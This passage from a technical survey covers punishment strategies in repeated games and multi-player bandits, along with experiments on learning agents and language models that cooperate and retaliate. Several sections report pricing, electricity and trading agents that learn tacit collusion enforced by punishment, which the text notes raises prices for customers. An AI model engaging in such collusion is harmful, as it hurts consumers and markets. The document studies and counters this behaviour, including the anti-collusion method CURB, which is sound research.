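A player who deviates with fewer than L rounds left escapes part of the punishment and can gain at most G. Every earlier deviation is followed by a full punishment, which reduces the deviator's payoff by at least as much as it gained. Only the last deviation can bring a net profit, so a player gains at most G over the whole game, however often it deviates. If G is of order log T, limited punishment supports an ε-Nash equilibrium with ε of the same order as under grim trigger.

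Lengthening the punishment does not help against a deviation in the last few rounds. The group can only reduce the possible gain from deviating or use a harsher punishment that cancels the gain in fewer rounds.

### Resuming cooperation

After a limited punishment, all the players have to start cooperating again in the same round. During the rotation, they hear an alarm at different times because each hears it only on reaching the arm where the player raising it is waiting. If each player counted L rounds of punishment from that moment, some would resume cooperating while others were still punishing, and the resulting collisions would raise a new alarm.

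The group could instead restrict alarms to fixed windows, like those SIC-GT already has before each exchange of messages, and start and end every punishment on a common schedule. Delaying an alarm until the next window gives a selfish player no advantage during the rotation, because it can do no better than take its own turn as long as the others keep to theirs.

The group must also decide whether to recount its members. If it does not, and the deviator was an attacker that has left, the two remaining players keep rotating over three arms. Each earns 0.467 per round instead of the 0.6 it could earn on the two best arms, and together they lose 267,000 over a million rounds.

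A new count takes about 7,200 rounds of random play, during which the two honest players lose about 3,700, slightly more than they lose during the punishment itself. A selfish player can also use the count to gain about 285 more, earning 0.506 per round by staying on the 0.9 arm while the others choose at random. The group has to include this gain in G, which adds 2,800 rounds to the punishment.

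### A player who never complies

Limited punishment works on a deviator that stops when cheating no longer benefits it. If a deviator cheats again as soon as each punishment ends, the group spends almost the whole game punishing, and the two punishers again lose about 739,000 over a million rounds. An attacker can cause such a loss with a single collision under grim trigger, and still needs very few, about 204, when each punishment lasts 4,900 rounds.

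Making each punishment twice as long as the one before does not help against such a player. The eighth punishment would last until the end of the game, so the attacker would need only eight collisions.

The group could also punish for a while and then give up the best arm. Suppose it punishes a persistent deviator for P rounds in total and yields for the rest. The deviator loses 0.236 per round in the first period and gains 0.433 per round in the second, because it then earns 0.9 instead of 0.467. Persistence is unprofitable only if

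0.236 × P ≥ 0.433 × (T − P),

so P must be at least 65% of the game. The two honest players would lose about 631,000 over a million rounds if they had to carry this out, compared with 433,000 if they yielded at once. A deviator that expects the group to give up sooner can simply wait. The group therefore has the same choice as under grim trigger. It can keep punishing and accept a linear loss, or yield and leave the deviator better off than those who complied.

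### Fitting the length to the offence

A fixed punishment length has to cover the largest gain from deviating, so it is too long for most offences. *Robust Learning for Repeated Stochastic Games via Meta-Gaming* (Crandall, 2014) describes a rule for two players that adjusts the length to the actual gain. If one player departs from an agreed plan, the other switches to the strategy that holds the deviator's reward as low as possible. It keeps punishing until the deviator is worse off, by at least a set margin, than if it had followed the plan.

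Under this rule, the player retaliates only if a deviation has lowered its own expected reward and its projected total for the round is below the running average of its past earnings. Crandall argues that this leniency can prevent cycles of unnecessary punishment, since rewards are often uncertain and the game may involve chance.

One of Crandall's examples is a small power grid that two households share for a day at a time. Household 2 can run a task worth 5.7 in the evening, but this uses the electricity that household 1 needs for a task worth 20.2. Household 1 can retaliate the next morning by running one of its own tasks early, which prevents household 2 from completing a task worth 22.2, so one morning of retaliation is enough to wipe out the gain. Household 1 may lose little by retaliating, because it can run its morning task at any time before eight o'clock.

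The players in SIC-GT cannot follow this rule exactly, because they don't know who deviated or what that player has earned since. But they know when the deviation was detected, and can use this to put an upper limit on the deviator's gain. They could agree on about 17 rounds of punishment for a collision during the final rotation and thousands for tampering detected earlier.

Shaki, Hartman and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Really Playing?*, use the same principle in a folk theorem for AI systems that each advise many clients. The clients play a game against each other, and each system wants its own clients to do well on average. The systems see how often clients chose each action, but not which system advised whom, so they review one system at a time. The system under review makes occasional test moves at random, and the others calculate the largest change it could have caused alone. If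 they see a larger change, they clear that system and review the next one. If they see too many smaller changes, they punish the system under review for a fixed number of periods and then resume cooperation.

After a review of T periods, the punishment lasts cT periods, rounded up. The proof chooses c so that

(best possible payoff + c × punishment payoff)/(1 + c) ≤ cooperative payoff.

Rearranging gives c ≥ (best − cooperative)/(cooperative − punishment), which is G/d for a system that cheats in every period of the review. In one of the paper's examples, a system earns 0 by cooperating, at most 1 by cheating and at most −0.587 under punishment, so the punishment has to last about 1.7 times as long as the review.

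Limiting the length of punishment also solves a problem with the batch test of Capitaine and colleagues. That test triggers permanent punishment, and in an endless game it is certain to do so eventually, even if everyone is honest. False accusations still recur under Shaki and colleagues' rule, but each leads to punishment for only a fixed number of periods, so the average loss stays small if they are rare enough.

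### When a cheat can leave

Punishment after the offence does not work if the cheat can move on to partners who do not know its past. Berker and Conitzer introduced a model in which anonymous players meet in pairs and can restart with a new partner at any time. Each new pair goes through a period of poor rewards, called hazing, before it cooperates fully. A cheat gains once but must go through hazing again with its next partner.

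In *Beyond Symmetry in Repeated Games with Restarts*, Fleischmann, Fragkia and Berker (2025) look for the least severe hazing that still deters cheating. In their first example, two partners earn 8 each by cooperating fully, 2 each by cooperating in a limited way and 1 each by defecting. A player who defects earns 17 against a full cooperator and 11 against a limited one.

Cheating on full cooperation thus gains 9. Each partner loses 7 in a round of mutual defection, so one such round is too little to deter cheating, and over two rounds each loses 14. The partners can do slightly better by defecting in the first round and cooperating in a limited way in the second, so that each loses 7 + 6 = 13. A player who then cheats in the third round earns 1 + 2 + 17 = 20 in three rounds, or 6.7 per round, before starting again with a new partner, which is less than the 8 per round it would have earned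 by staying. The partners cannot begin with limited cooperation, because a cheat could then earn 11 from every new partner.

Fleischmann and colleagues proved that finding the sequence that loses the least reward is NP-hard in general. If the eventual cooperation maximises the partners' total reward, an algorithm can find this sequence in time that depends on the size of the payoffs as well as the number of actions. The sequence may be unfair. In one game, both partners later earn 99 per round, but in the first round one earns 5 and the other 50.

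Hazing lowers the payoff of every honest pair, even if nobody ever cheats. But the loss does not grow with the length of the partnership, and nobody has to detect a culprit after it has left.

### Falling back on a no-regret algorithm

Each player can protect its own reward instead of trying to hurt the deviator. In a no-regret fallback, players who detect a deviation stop cooperating, and each runs an algorithm that keeps its own regret sublinear.

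Crippa, Gur and Light (2023) construct strategies of this kind in *Equilibria in Repeated Games under No-Regret with Dynamic Benchmarks*. The players follow a repeating schedule of joint actions. Each player sees only its own payoff, compares it with the payoff the schedule should have produced, and switches permanently to a learning algorithm the first time the two differ. This test works because payoffs in their repeated game are not random. A radio whose transmissions sometimes fail would need a statistical test.

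They use a stricter measure than external regret. It compares the player with the best sequence of actions x_1, …, x_T that changes at most C times:

max Σ [u(x_t, others' actions in round t) − u(a_t, others' actions in round t)],

where u is the player's payoff and a_t is the action it took. With C = 0, this is external regret. In their example, a seller's competitor charges a high price for the first third of the game and a low one afterwards. A seller who changed its price once would earn 2T/3 more than one who kept to either price throughout. Typical algorithms can keep this regret to about √(TC), ignoring logarithmic factors, or 10,000 for a hundred changes in a million rounds.

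The follow-up paper *Equilibria under Dynamic Benchmark Consistency in Non-Stationary Multi-Agent Systems* (Crippa, Gur and Light, 2025) extends the analysis to games that change over time. In a simulation, customers became more sensitive to price halfway through the season. Two sellers running Exp3, a standard no-regret algorithm, did not converge to the new equilibrium, but two running a version designed for changing conditions did. Radios whose channels change in quality would need the second kind of algorithm as their fallback.

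Crippa and colleagues proved that the stricter measure does not change which long-run patterns of play the players can reach together, as long as C grows slowly enough for low regret to be possible. These patterns make up the Hannan set, or the set of coarse correlated equilibria. In each of them, no player would have earned more on average by always choosing the same action.

The schedule must have no regret, because a player whose partner never deviates never switches to the fallback. This rules out mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, which has linear external regret. The rotation in the four-arm example meets this requirement because its external regret is negative.

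### A guarantee for each learner

Collina, Fullerton and colleagues (2026), in *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games*, prove a guarantee for swap regret. A swap is a rule φ that replaces each action with a fixed alternative, such as "whenever you chose arm 1, choose arm 3 instead". Swap regret is the most a player could have gained from any such rule:

max over φ of Σ [u(φ(a_t), others' actions) − u(a_t, others' actions)].

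It is never smaller than external regret, because always choosing the same action is also a swap.

In their model, several learners face an "optimizer", such as the owner of a marketplace where the learners sell. The common algorithm keeps each learner's swap regret sublinear and gives the optimizer no lasting advantage from changing its tactics over time. But another learner might abandon the algorithm, so each one also checks whether its rewards fit the plan:

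1. It simulates the common algorithm to predict how much it could gain from each swap if the other learners complied.
2. It chooses at random in a small share of rounds, about 3% for a million rounds, so that it can estimate the value of every action from its own rewards.
3. If the estimated gains drift too far from the predictions, it switches permanently to a no-swap-regret algorithm by Blum and Mansour.

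Their Theorem A.5 states that a complying learner's expected swap regret is sublinear whatever the other learners and the optimizer do. If all learners comply over T rounds, the probability that any of them switches by mistake is at most of order 1/T². For a million rounds, that probability is less than one in three trillion.

Each learner switches only when its own test fails, so nobody has to identify the deviator or raise an alarm. This avoids much of the credibility problem from the previous section, because a learner switches to protect its own reward.

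The guarantee takes effect very slowly, however, because the bound on regret per round shrinks only like 1/log T. With two learners and four actions each, the bound still exceeds the largest possible loss after a million rounds, so it guarantees nothing at that point. The learners must also know their payoff functions and see the optimizer's actions, whereas players in a bandit problem have to learn the payoffs. The common algorithm must compute a Nash equilibrium in every round, and Collina and colleagues proved that, under a standard assumption about computational difficulty, no efficient algorithm can achieve the same guarantees in all games.

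### How strongly the fallback deters

In the four-arm example, a no-swap-regret fallback rewards the deviator. Suppose the deviator stays on the 0.9 arm and the other two players switch to algorithms with sublinear swap regret. Whenever one of them chooses the 0.9 arm, it earns nothing. The other honest player can block only one of the remaining arms at a time. However that player divides its time, at least one of those arms would have given the first an average reward of 0.12 or more in the rounds it spent on the 0.9 arm.

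If a learner spends 10,000 rounds on the 0.9 arm, its swap regret is at least 1,200. A learner with sublinear swap regret can therefore spend only a share of the game on that arm that shrinks toward zero, so it has to leave the arm to the deviator. The deviator then earns nearly 0.9 per round instead of 0.467, a gain of up to 433,000 over a million rounds. Boursier and Perchet found this weakness in algorithms that defend against jammers.

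Falling back to a no-regret algorithm deters defection in the prisoner's dilemma. After one player defects, the other player's algorithm soon learns to defect too, because defecting is better whatever the opponent does. The first defector then earns about 1 per round instead of 2, which is almost as low as under grim trigger.

The difference comes from the Stackelberg value, which is the most a player can earn by committing to a strategy in advance and letting the other respond as well as it can. Collina and colleagues recall that in two-player games, an opponent cannot earn more than this in the long run against a learner with no swap regret. In the prisoner's dilemma the value is 1, which is less than the payoff from cooperation. In the bandit, a player who commits to the best arm can expect the others to avoid it, so the value is 0.9. A fallback is therefore a useful threat only if the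 Stackelberg value is lower than the payoff from cooperation.

The fallback can also cause large losses after a single deviation or a false alarm, because low regret does not determine where the players settle. If each player settles on a different one of the three best arms, the group loses almost nothing. But they could settle in the mixed equilibrium, where no player has any regret and two honest players together lose 628,000 over a million rounds.

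The table compares the four responses in the four-arm example by the joint loss of the two honest players relative to full cooperation. The losses are calculated for a horizon of a million rounds, a deviation near the start and punishers who already know the arms.

| Response | Does it deter a selfish player? | Cost of one trigger | Cost against a persistent deviator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent punishment | Yes | 739,000 | 739,000 |
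| Punishment for 4,900 rounds | Yes, if it can gain at most 500 before each punishment | 3,600, plus 3,700 for a new count | About 739,000 |
| No-regret fallback | No, it can keep the best arm | Almost nothing to 628,000, depending on where the players settle | About 433,000, plus the cost of learning |
| Yielding | No, it can keep the best arm | Almost nothing if the players return once the arm is free | 433,000 |

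## Punishments that trained agents use

SIC-GT punishes deviators because Boursier and Perchet wrote the punishment into the algorithm. Agents that learn by trial and error can also start punishing each other without being told to. In several experiments from 2026, most of the punishments they learned were short, and some left the punishers only slightly worse off.

### Sellers that punish for one period

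In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) had two software sellers set prices in a simulated market for 50,000 periods, and repeated this 100 times. Each seller saw its own profit and both prices from the previous period. The sellers learned with soft actor-critic, a method in which neural networks estimate what each price will earn and choose the next one. On a scale where 0 is the profit under one-round competition and 1 is the monopoly profit, the sellers' profits ended at about 0.3 on average.

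To look for punishment, Frick switched off the learning and forced one seller to charge, for one period, the price that would maximize its immediate profit. Both sellers then went back to their learned rules. In 36% of these tests, the deviation was unprofitable. In those cases, prices typically dropped for one period and then gradually climbed back to their old level.

The 36% figure is weaker evidence about punishment than it seems. After only 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to the competitive level, 41% of deviations were unprofitable, probably because undercutting an already low price gains little. The path of prices after a deviation is better evidence. The median deviation also gained only 0.003%, and even profitable ones rarely gained more than 1%. In about a fifth of the simulations where deviating was profitable, the rival did punish the deviation, but too weakly to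 deter it.

Some punishments did not end. In one run that Frick mapped in detail, the sellers forgave small deviations, but after a large one they both moved to a price near the competitive level and stayed there. Frick measured the deviator's gain but not the punisher's loss. In a run like this, the punisher would keep losing profit in every later period, as under grim trigger.

### Generators that see only prices

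Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026), in *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, simulated four power generators on a small network. In each round, the generators bid prices for their electricity, and an operator buys the cheapest combination that the lines can carry. Each agent sees its own output and profit and the price at every point of the network, but not the other agents' bids. Like a radio in SIC-GT, it cannot tell who deviated.

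Seredyński and Tsaousoglou trained agents in 18 versions of this market, for 100,000 rounds each, and tested three in which collusion seemed most likely. In each test, they forced one generator to deviate for a while by bidding for the highest immediate profit. In two of the three markets, other generators lowered their bids, which reduced the deviator's profit, and later returned to their old bids. All three rivals joined the punishment in one of these markets. In the other, one rival hardly reacted, and Seredyński and Tsaousoglou suggest that it could leave the punishing to the other two. In the third market, no generator punished the deviator, and it kept its gain.

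When Seredyński and Tsaousoglou retrained the agents with very little memory and almost no concern for future profits, the punishments disappeared. Bids did not consistently fall, however, because congested power lines shield generators from competition even without threats of punishment. Their plots show how the punishments unfold, but they give no figures for how long the punishments last or how much the punishers lose.

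### Traders whose punishment costs them little

*Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes* does measure how punishing affects the punisher. In Koulouris and Campajola's (2026) experiment, two agents must each sell 100 units of the same asset in ten steps. Every sale lowers the price for both, so both do better if neither sells too fast at the start. They trained ten pairs of agents for 40,000 episodes each. All ten pairs learned to sell more slowly in the opening steps than they would in the Nash equilibrium, which lowered their costs.

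They then trained a new agent against the average schedule of these pairs, and it found a profitable deviation. When they made one member of each original pair copy the new agent's first trade, the other member sold more in steps 2 to 5 and less later. The extra sales pushed the price down while the deviator still had most of its units left. The adjustment was small, roughly a tenth of a unit per step or less, but it cost the deviator more than it had gained by deviating.

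This happened in all 10,000 cases that Koulouris and Campajola compared. However, the simulated price has almost no random movement and the 500 test episodes for each pair and role are nearly identical, so the evidence is closer to 20 separate cases.

On average, the punisher earned about as much as it would have by yielding, which means ignoring the deviation and keeping to its usual schedule. It therefore lost little or nothing by the second of the three benchmarks for the punishers' loss. It did lose something compared with its best reply, since nearby schedules would have earned it more and hurt the deviator less.

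During training, first trades like the forced one, and the extra selling that followed them, became more common until about episode 18,000 and then rarer. This pattern is consistent with the agents learning that deviation is unprofitable, but they were also exploring less and less by then, which would make unusual trades rarer anyway.

### Why a short memory favours short punishment

An agent can punish for a fixed number of rounds only if it can tell how many have passed. Suppose two players in the prisoner's dilemma remember only the previous round. Under a rule called Pavlov, a player cooperates if both made the same move in that round and defects otherwise. After one player defects, both defect once and then both cooperate again. That one round of mutual defection is just enough to cancel the defector's gain, as in the previous section.

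Grim trigger needs no more memory than Pavlov. A player who cooperates only after mutual cooperation will defect forever once anyone has defected, because each round of mutual defection leads to another. If both players follow the same fixed rule and remember only the last round, they cannot defect together for exactly two rounds, because the second round looks the same to them as the first. A short memory therefore makes it hard to punish for more than one round without punishing forever. Koulouris and Campajola cite a 2025 result by Bertrand and colleagues that gives conditions under which a Q-learner playing against itself moves towards Pavlov.

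Frick's sellers avoid this limit because they can choose any price in a range, and their current prices show how far the punishment has progressed. After both have charged a low price, each raises its price slightly every period until they return to the old level. Prices recover only if both sellers raise them together.

Exploration probably also makes permanent punishment less likely. While agents are learning, they keep trying unusual actions. If each of these actions started a punishment that never ended, the agents would have few chances to discover that cooperation earns them more reward.

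### When deterrence harms customers

Cooperation between sellers or generators means higher prices for their customers, so a regulator may want the threats between them to fail. Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, propose a method called CURB, which penalises a seller for retaliating. It compares the seller's behaviour after a rival's low price with its behaviour after a high one, and subtracts from its reward

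λ × ½ × Σ |P(price after a low price) − P(price after a high price)|,

where the sum runs over all the prices the seller can choose, P is the probability of each, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose a seller has two possible prices and charges the high one 90% of the time after a rival's high price but only 20% of the time after a low one. The difference is 0.7. With λ = 0.2, the seller loses 0.14 per round, on a scale where its monopoly profit is 1. A seller that ignores its rival's last price loses nothing.

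The penalty alone only partly reduced collusion. Two sellers that never react to each other can still both charge the monopoly price if neither discovers that undercutting would raise its profit. CURB therefore also gives each seller five invented experiences every 100 rounds, in which the seller undercuts its rivals and none of them retaliates. Without CURB, two sellers using Q-learning reached 0.88 on the same profit scale as Frick's. With both parts of CURB and λ = 0.2, they ended at 0.003. A λ of 0.05 had little effect, and three sellers needed a λ of 0.5.

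Sivachandran and Paleja prove that, with a large enough λ, two sellers' learning cannot settle on strategies that include a punishment path of the kind Abreu described. The proof requires λ to be at least as large as the whole range of payoffs in a round, which is probably well above the 0.2 that worked in practice. The proof does not cover three or more sellers or the invented experiences.

CURB changes each seller's learning rule, so somebody would have to make firms adopt a rule that lowers their profits. Applying it to a group such as the radios would also remove useful threats, because a member that punishes cheaters is reacting to what others have done. The designer can avoid this by choosing which actions count as defections.

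### Punishment that fades when it does not work

*Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) presents APC, a method for agents in settings where cooperation is wanted. An agent using APC can reduce another agent's reward, but loses some of its own by doing so. A neural network first learns which of the other agent's actions would hurt the punishing agent most. The more harmful an action is, the more reward the punishment takes from both agents.

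The agent does not punish every defection. It divides the past into windows of equal length and counts those in which punishment failed, roughly meaning that defections remained common and did not decrease. It then punishes with probability

p = 1 − (windows in which punishment failed) / (windows so far).

If punishment failed in six windows out of ten, the agent punishes 40% of defections in the next one.

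Tang and colleagues first tested APC in a public goods game. Five players can each contribute 1 unit, which the game triples and divides equally among all five. A contributor gets back 0.6 of its own unit, so it loses 0.4. If the other four players each fine a non-contributor, any fine above 0.1 should make contributing worthwhile. In the experiments, the agents needed a fine of at least 0.3 to cooperate fully at every punishment cost tested, up to 1.4. A fine of 0.2 was enough only when the punisher's cost was 0.4 or less, because higher costs made it harder for the agents to learn to cooperate.

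The other four games take place on small maps with 2 to 12 agents. The table gives the maximum fine, which is also the most a punisher can lose by punishing, and the group's total reward with APC and with two altered versions of it.

| Game | How an agent defects | Fine and cost | APC | With an untrained harm network | With p always 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin Game | Takes a coin of the other's colour | 1.1 | 24.6 | 0.01 | 24.6 |
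| Snowdrift | Leaves the snow for others to clear | 2.1 | 119.6 | 31.8 | 119.5 |
| Stag hunt | Hunts a hare alone | 0.4 | 19.0 | 0.01 | 19.0 |
| Foraging | Harvests berries that degrade the resource | 0.7 | 439.3 | 60.6 | 438.8 |

APC did better than seven other methods, in all of which agents could also punish. One was ordinary independent learning. Another, LOLA, takes into account how the other agents learn. In a third, D3C, agents gradually take on a share of each other's rewards. D3C did well in the Coin Game but worse than independent learning in the foraging game. Two of the seven methods gave agents extra reward for punishing. With one of these, both agents in the Coin Game ended up punishing every action and never learned to collect coins.

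The last column shows little effect from the adaptive probability, but these scores leave out both the fines and the cost of imposing them. They also come from groups in which every agent runs the same method, and such agents soon stop defecting, which leaves little to punish. Tang and colleagues did find a difference when they tested APC against opponents programmed always to defect. The APC agents punished these opponents often at first and then less and less, while the version with p fixed at 1 kept punishing.

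The formula implies that APC can punish far less than it would at the full rate. APC counts the first two windows as successes. Against an opponent that defects in every round, all later windows count as failures, so p falls to 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. Over 1,000 windows, the agent punishes about as much as it would in nine or ten windows at the full rate, and its total punishment grows only logarithmically with the length of the game.

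The defections themselves still reduce the agent's payoff in every round, so its total loss can remain linear. A selfish player who knows the rule could also keep defecting until the others have almost given up, like the persistent deviator in the previous section.

### Alternatives to punishment for language models

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared four ways of getting language models to cooperate.

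- **Repetition:** the same players meet again and can respond to each other's past moves.
- **Reputation:** players change partners every round and see what the new partner did before. A fuller version also shows how earlier partners had behaved.
- **Mediation:** players can let a mediator act for them, under a rule that everyone knows in advance. For example, it might cooperate only if all players use it.
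- **Contracts:** players can agree on payments to each other that depend on what they do.

Their theorem concerns games in which some outcome gives every player more than a one-round equilibrium does. In these games, mediation and contracts can each support that outcome in a subgame-perfect equilibrium. Repetition and the fuller version of reputation can too, if the game is likely enough to continue after each round. The proof uses threats to return to the one-round equilibrium. The theorem does not rule out bad outcomes, since always defecting remains an equilibrium.

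The experiments used the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game and the traveler's dilemma, in which two sellers are tempted to undercut each other step by step. The players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, all since overtaken by newer models. Each had instructions to maximise its own points. Repeated games lasted 15 rounds, and in each round the models saw the previous three. Later rounds counted for less, as if the game had an 80% chance of continuing after each round. The prisoner's dilemma had the same payoffs as in the first section, so grim trigger needs only a 50% chance of continuing.

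In the table, a score of 0 means that everyone defects and 1 means that everyone cooperates. The second column of scores is for a population in which the more successful models gradually replace the others.

| Mechanism | All six models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 0.32 | – |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.23 | – |
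| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

In the mixed population, mediation and contracts, which don't require players to punish each other over later rounds, had the highest scores. Mediation's lead over repetition is within the margin of error, while the lead for contracts is clearer. After selection, all three did about equally well. Tewolde and colleagues did not measure how much of the loss under repetition came from punishment. Some of it had another cause, since several models often defected in the first round of the public goods game and the traveler's dilemma, before there was anything to punish.

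Contracts move reward instead of destroying it, like the transfers between two partners described earlier. If a contract in the prisoner's dilemma makes a lone defector give 2 of its 3 units of reward to the other player, each player does better by cooperating whatever the other does. But the players need someone to enforce the transfer. A mediator still relies on a threat, but carries it out within the same round, so no player has to decide later whether punishing is worthwhile.

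Under the reputation mechanisms, the models punished defection more readily than they rewarded cooperation. They defected against 80% to 100% of partners who had defected in the previous round, and they cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record.

### Retaliation and forgiveness

*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) traces a single episode of retaliation. In each of ten rounds, two agents running on Gemini Pro each chose a quantity x to produce and earned x × (15 − total quantity). Each earns 25 if both produce 5, the one-round equilibrium, and 28.1 if both cut back to 3.75. The agents started at 5 and reached 3.75 by the fifth round.

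In the sixth round, Yao and colleagues forced one agent to produce 5.625, its most profitable deviation, and the other agent responded by producing 5. In the seventh, they cut the deviating agent's production to 2.5, and the other agent immediately returned to 3.75. They pair each response with the move in the same round, although the agents are supposed to choose simultaneously. The payoff formula gives the cost of the retaliation.

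| Response to a quantity of 5.625 | Responding agent earns | Deviator earns |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at 3.75 | 21.1 | 31.6 |
| Best reply, 4.69 | 22.0 | 26.4 |
| Retaliate with 5 | 21.9 | 24.6 |

The agent that retaliated earned only 0.1 less than it would have with its best reply, and more than it would have by yielding. It still earned 6.2 less than under cooperation. When the deviator then cut its production, the retaliating agent earned 32.8 and recovered most of that loss. As with the traders, a player gives up little by punishing here because punishment is close to its most profitable action. SIC-GT's punishers give up more, since they spend many of their rounds colliding with each other.

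The agents may not have come up with retaliation by themselves. The prompt's instructions for a related game are to match a cooperative opponent and, if exploited, to punish the opponent in the next round. Cooperation weakened towards the end. One agent raised its quantity to 4.5 in the ninth round, and an agent played its best reply in the last round.

### Unidentified deviators and long games

Few of these experiments test punishment by a group that cannot tell who deviated. Most have only two players or let the agents see each other's moves. In one variant, Yao and colleagues used more than two agents and told them only the total quantity. Cooperation failed and the agents acted somewhat erratically, although the total is all an agent needs to calculate its own payoff. The generators did learn to punish when they saw only prices, but during training their learning algorithm could use information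 about the whole market that the agents did not have when bidding.

Most of the games are also short. The traders play for ten steps and the language models for ten or fifteen rounds, so even an agent that punishes until the end loses only a few rounds of reward. Frick's sellers trained for 50,000 periods, but the test measured their profits for only 100 periods after a deviation. The deviation lasted one period, or five in a further check.
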